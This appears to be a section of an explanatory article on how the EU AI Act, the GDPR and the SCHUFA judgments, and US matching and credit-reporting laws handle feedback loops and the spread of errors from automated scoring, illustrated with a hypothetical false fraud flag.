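Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of these systems must remove the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any loop that remains. The rule does not prescribe a method, so a developer might keep a holdout group, reweight the training data or stop the system from learning from its own decisions.

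### What Article 15(4) covers and leaves out

The Act identifies high-risk systems in two annexes. Annex III lists uses, including credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and covers AI in products that need an independent safety assessment. A model like the Dutch one for childcare benefits would therefore be high-risk, as would many hospital risk models. Neither annex covers Zillow's estimates. Annex III covers police tools that assess individuals, but a program that only ranks places seems to fall outside it. The Act explicitly exempts programs that banks use to detect financial fraud. Robodebt's averaging may not count as AI, because people wrote the whole rule.

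Even for a high-risk system, the feedback-loop rule in Article 15(4) applies only if the system keeps learning. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so the rule probably doesn't cover a hospital model that engineers retrain by hand every year, although its feedback loop can do the same damage. The rule also doesn't cover a fixed model that passes its score to another organisation, because the score doesn't return to the model as input.

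Article 10 of the EU AI Act, on data, partly addresses feedback loops. Providers, the Act's term for those who develop a system or have it developed, must examine their training data for biases that could endanger people, harm their rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 10* singles out data in which outputs influence later inputs. This duty also covers models that do not keep learning once in use. A company that retrains a benefits office's model on the office's past fraud findings would therefore have to check whether the old model had skewed them, but it would not have to find out what other organisations did with the old model's scores.

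Article 15(1) may also cover feedback loops, since it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that a model's outputs can shift the data it later receives. A fixed model whose performance declined for this reason could arguably breach Article 15(1), even though Article 15(4) does not apply to it.

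To check for bias, a developer may need sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin. The 2026 amendments allow organisations that use high-risk systems, and those that develop or use other AI, to process such data for this purpose where strictly necessary, especially where outputs influence later inputs. The amendments do not require anyone to carry out these checks.

### Logs and monitoring

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform after release, including, "where relevant", how they interact with other AI systems. This is the closest the Act comes to regulating hidden loops. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, which may include the patrol records that would reveal a loop in policing.

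Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Many errors, like Robodebt's, take years to surface, and by then an office that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have those from when the error began.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticises the logs that developers usually keep. These record inputs, outputs and errors, but many serious failures come from how people and AI systems share the work, such as unclear roles or weak oversight. Article 14 of the Act separately requires human oversight, but if a log doesn't record whether an official read the file before accepting a fraud score, an inspector can't tell whether the oversight took place.

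### The new dates and the missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. Systems on the Annex III list must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those under Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisors were late, and argued that the original dates would have raised companies' costs unjustifiably. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 15(4).

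Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers may keep selling copies of the same model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A bank that installs a credit-scoring program in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 15(4) applying. It is unclear whether learning after release counts as a design change.

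Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* dates the monitoring duty from 2 August 2026. The duty can have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that providers must monitor compliance with do not apply until then.

Standards matter because Article 15(4) sets no number for how far a developer must reduce a loop. If a company follows an approved standard, authorities assume it complies with the matching part of the Act, which is called a *presumption of conformity*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard before granting this status. A standard on quality management took effect in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI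 Act regulatory purposes*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the two on logging were still unfinished in June. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how standards bodies develop AI standards.

### Corrections under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, whether or not they use AI. Under Article 16, people can have their inaccurate data corrected, and they should normally get an answer within a month. Under Article 19, an organisation that corrects a record must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also name these recipients if the person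 asks. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people who ask are generally entitled to the names of those who received their data.

These rights depend on someone noticing the error, and people on the Dutch fraud list did not know the list existed. The correction also has to pass through the same chain of organisations as the error. If each organisation passes on nine corrections in ten, only 73 per cent reach the third recipient. Article 19 does not expressly require recipients to correct their copies, though their own duty of accuracy suggests that they should. The EU's 2016 directive on police data is stricter. It requires authorities to apply the corrections they receive and, when they correct data themselves, to inform the authority that supplied the data.

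Scores are harder to correct than facts. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a person can have both the inputs and the resulting score corrected. But an unfair score is hard to prove inaccurate if the inputs and the arithmetic are correct.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

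A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave her a score of 85.96 per cent. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data and delete what was wrong. It disclosed the score and some general information about its method, but withheld the rest as a business secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because lenders were free to use its scores as they wished.

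In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit affects people significantly, so the remaining question was whether the score was a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

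The court also considered what would happen if the score did not count as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it, because it generally doesn't have the information, as Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* notes. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* describes the ruling as placing the duties of Article 22 on the agency as well as the lender. The judgment did not ban credit scores. The German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception, according to the National Law Review.

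Verfassungsblog's main criticism is that the legal status of a score now depends on how its buyer uses it. The same score is a decision if one bank refuses everyone below 90 per cent, but not if another weighs it against income and savings. The agency has to inform people before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how lenders, landlords or employers will use the score. Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit score as a decision. This would be simpler to apply, but it would also burden agencies whose scores have little influence.

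On the same day, the Court ruled that credit agencies may not keep records of a discharged bankruptcy for longer than the public register does. The German register deleted them after six months, while SCHUFA had kept its copies for three years. In February 2025, the Court strengthened the right to an explanation in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone company. It held that the credit-scoring company must explain in plain terms how it used her data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, an authority or a court must weigh the company's interests against hers.

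In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR, so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not amend the article.

### Two older American rules

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers federal agencies that compare databases to check people's benefits. An agency may not cut, suspend or refuse a benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information. It must confirm the amount of money and whether and when the person had access to it. It must also notify the person and allow time, usually 30 days, to contest the finding.

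Robodebt would have failed the third check because its error was about when people had earned their money. The American rule also makes the agency do the checking, whereas Robodebt left people to find old payslips.

Agencies can waive verification for some records they have good reason to trust, and since 2016 the law has exempted matches by inspectors general, the officials who investigate fraud within agencies. The law also applies only to comparisons of databases, so it may not cover a risk score that an office calculates from its own files. Critics argue that the procedure is slow and discourages useful matches. These are real drawbacks, but the Australian government spent more on undoing Robodebt than it had unlawfully claimed.

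The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 relies on the person to find the error. A lender that refuses credit because of a credit report must say which agency supplied it. The person can then see the report and dispute an entry. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate, must pass the dispute to whoever supplied the information, and must delete whatever it can't verify. The supplier must also investigate and, if it finds a mistake, tell the other national agencies to which it sent the data. If the person asks, the agency must notify anyone who received the report in the past six months, and any employer who received it in the past two years, of a deletion.

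Unlike the GDPR, the credit law applies in the same way whether the lender relied on the report heavily or only a little, so it avoids the uncertainty that Verfassungsblog criticises. But it covers only consumer reports, and people must start the process themselves.

### Pre-approved model changes

Medical device manufacturers in the United States normally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a device, which discourages them from updating AI models. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will retrain and test each version, and the risks. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

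The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning. They do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and the first assessment covered.

Neither arrangement solves the problem of outcomes that a model has changed. Suppose a plan allows a hospital to recalibrate a model every six months, as long as its predictions match the latest records. The harmful recalibration of the blood pressure model would pass this test, and pre-approval would put it into use sooner. A sound plan would specify how to count treated patients, or require a holdout group where that is ethical.

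### One false fraud flag

Suppose a benefit office's AI program compares claims with tax records and mistakes a claimant for an employed woman with the same name and date of birth. It flags the claimant for fraud. The office stops her benefit, records a debt of €3,000 and reports it to a credit agency. The agency lowers her score, and a bank refuses her a loan.

In the United States, the matching law should stop the error at the office, because staff would have to confirm that the income was hers before they changed her benefit. In the EU, the AI Act's rules on feedback loops offer her little protection. The program would be high-risk, but a mistaken identity is not a feedback loop, and the duties concern the system's design more than her individual case. Article 22 of the GDPR applies if the office stopped the payment without real human review. A law would then have to authorise the automated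 decision and give her safeguards. If an official looked at the flag and believed it, Article 22 does not apply to the office's decision.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, she can demand an explanation from the credit agency if the bank relied heavily on its score, and the explanation should reveal the debt. In the United States, she can dispute the entry with the agency. The agency then asks the office, which may find the debt in its own file and confirm it. The office would be comparing two copies of the same mistake, as the AI agent did when it checked a report against another agent's message. Only the tax records can show that the income belonged to someone else.

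Once the office accepts the mistake, Article 19 requires it to tell the agency, which must tell the bank. The bank should correct its copy, but neither European nor American law requires it to reconsider the loan, so the claimant has to apply again.

| Rule | Where it can stop the error | How the error can get past |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15(4) | In the office's next model, if false flags have skewed its training data | One mistaken match need not show up as bias |
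| GDPR, Articles 16 and 19 | At all three organisations, after a correction | Nobody notices, or one organisation fails to pass the correction on |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the SCHUFA judgment | At the office or the agency | An official approves the flag, or the bank gives the score little weight |
| US matching law | At the office, before the benefit stops | The flag comes from a risk score and not from a match |
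| US credit law | At the agency, after a dispute | The office confirms its own record |

The false finding may also remain in the office's training data as a confirmed case of fraud. Article 19 concerns copies of the record, and no rule requires the office to retrain a model because of one corrected label. One wrong label hardly matters, but if the program often mixes up people who have common surnames, the next model will learn from these labels to flag such people. Article 10 requires a provider to look for this kind of bias.

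### Evidence on enforcement

No authority has yet enforced Article 15(4), because it does not apply until December 2027. A provider that breaches it could then be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (for large companies, whichever is higher), but the fine would not correct anyone's record.

Data protection authorities have imposed fines, often late. The fine for the Dutch fraud list came two years after the tax administration stopped using the list. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had automatically rejected credit card applications and then failed to explain why to customers who asked.

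The American credit rules have the longest record, and it is mixed. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in five had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute, and about one in twenty had an error serious enough to make borrowing more expensive. Disputes can work, but many errors had stayed in the files until researchers asked people to look. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the credit agency Equifax to pay $15 million for failing to investigate disputes properly.

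Federal courts may also deny damages for a false record until it has been sent to someone else. TransUnion, another credit agency, compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked anyone whose name matched. One man learned he had been marked when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could claim damages over the false alerts. The dissenting judges thought a misleading alert in someone's file was harm enough.

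The matching law depends largely on the agencies it regulates, whose own boards approve each match. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agencies disagreed about which matches the law covered and applied it inconsistently.
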